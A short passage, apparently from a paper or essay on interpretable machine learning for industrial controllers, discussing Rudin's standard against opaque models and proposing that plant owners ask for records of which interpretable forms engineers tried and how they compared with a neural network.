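Rudin has proposed a stricter standard for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, under which nobody should use an opaque model unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Such a proof is infeasible for most controllers, since even the exact solver for small trees produced one only on very small problems. A plant owner could more realistically ask for a record of which readable forms the engineers tried, at what sizes, and how much worse each performed than the network.
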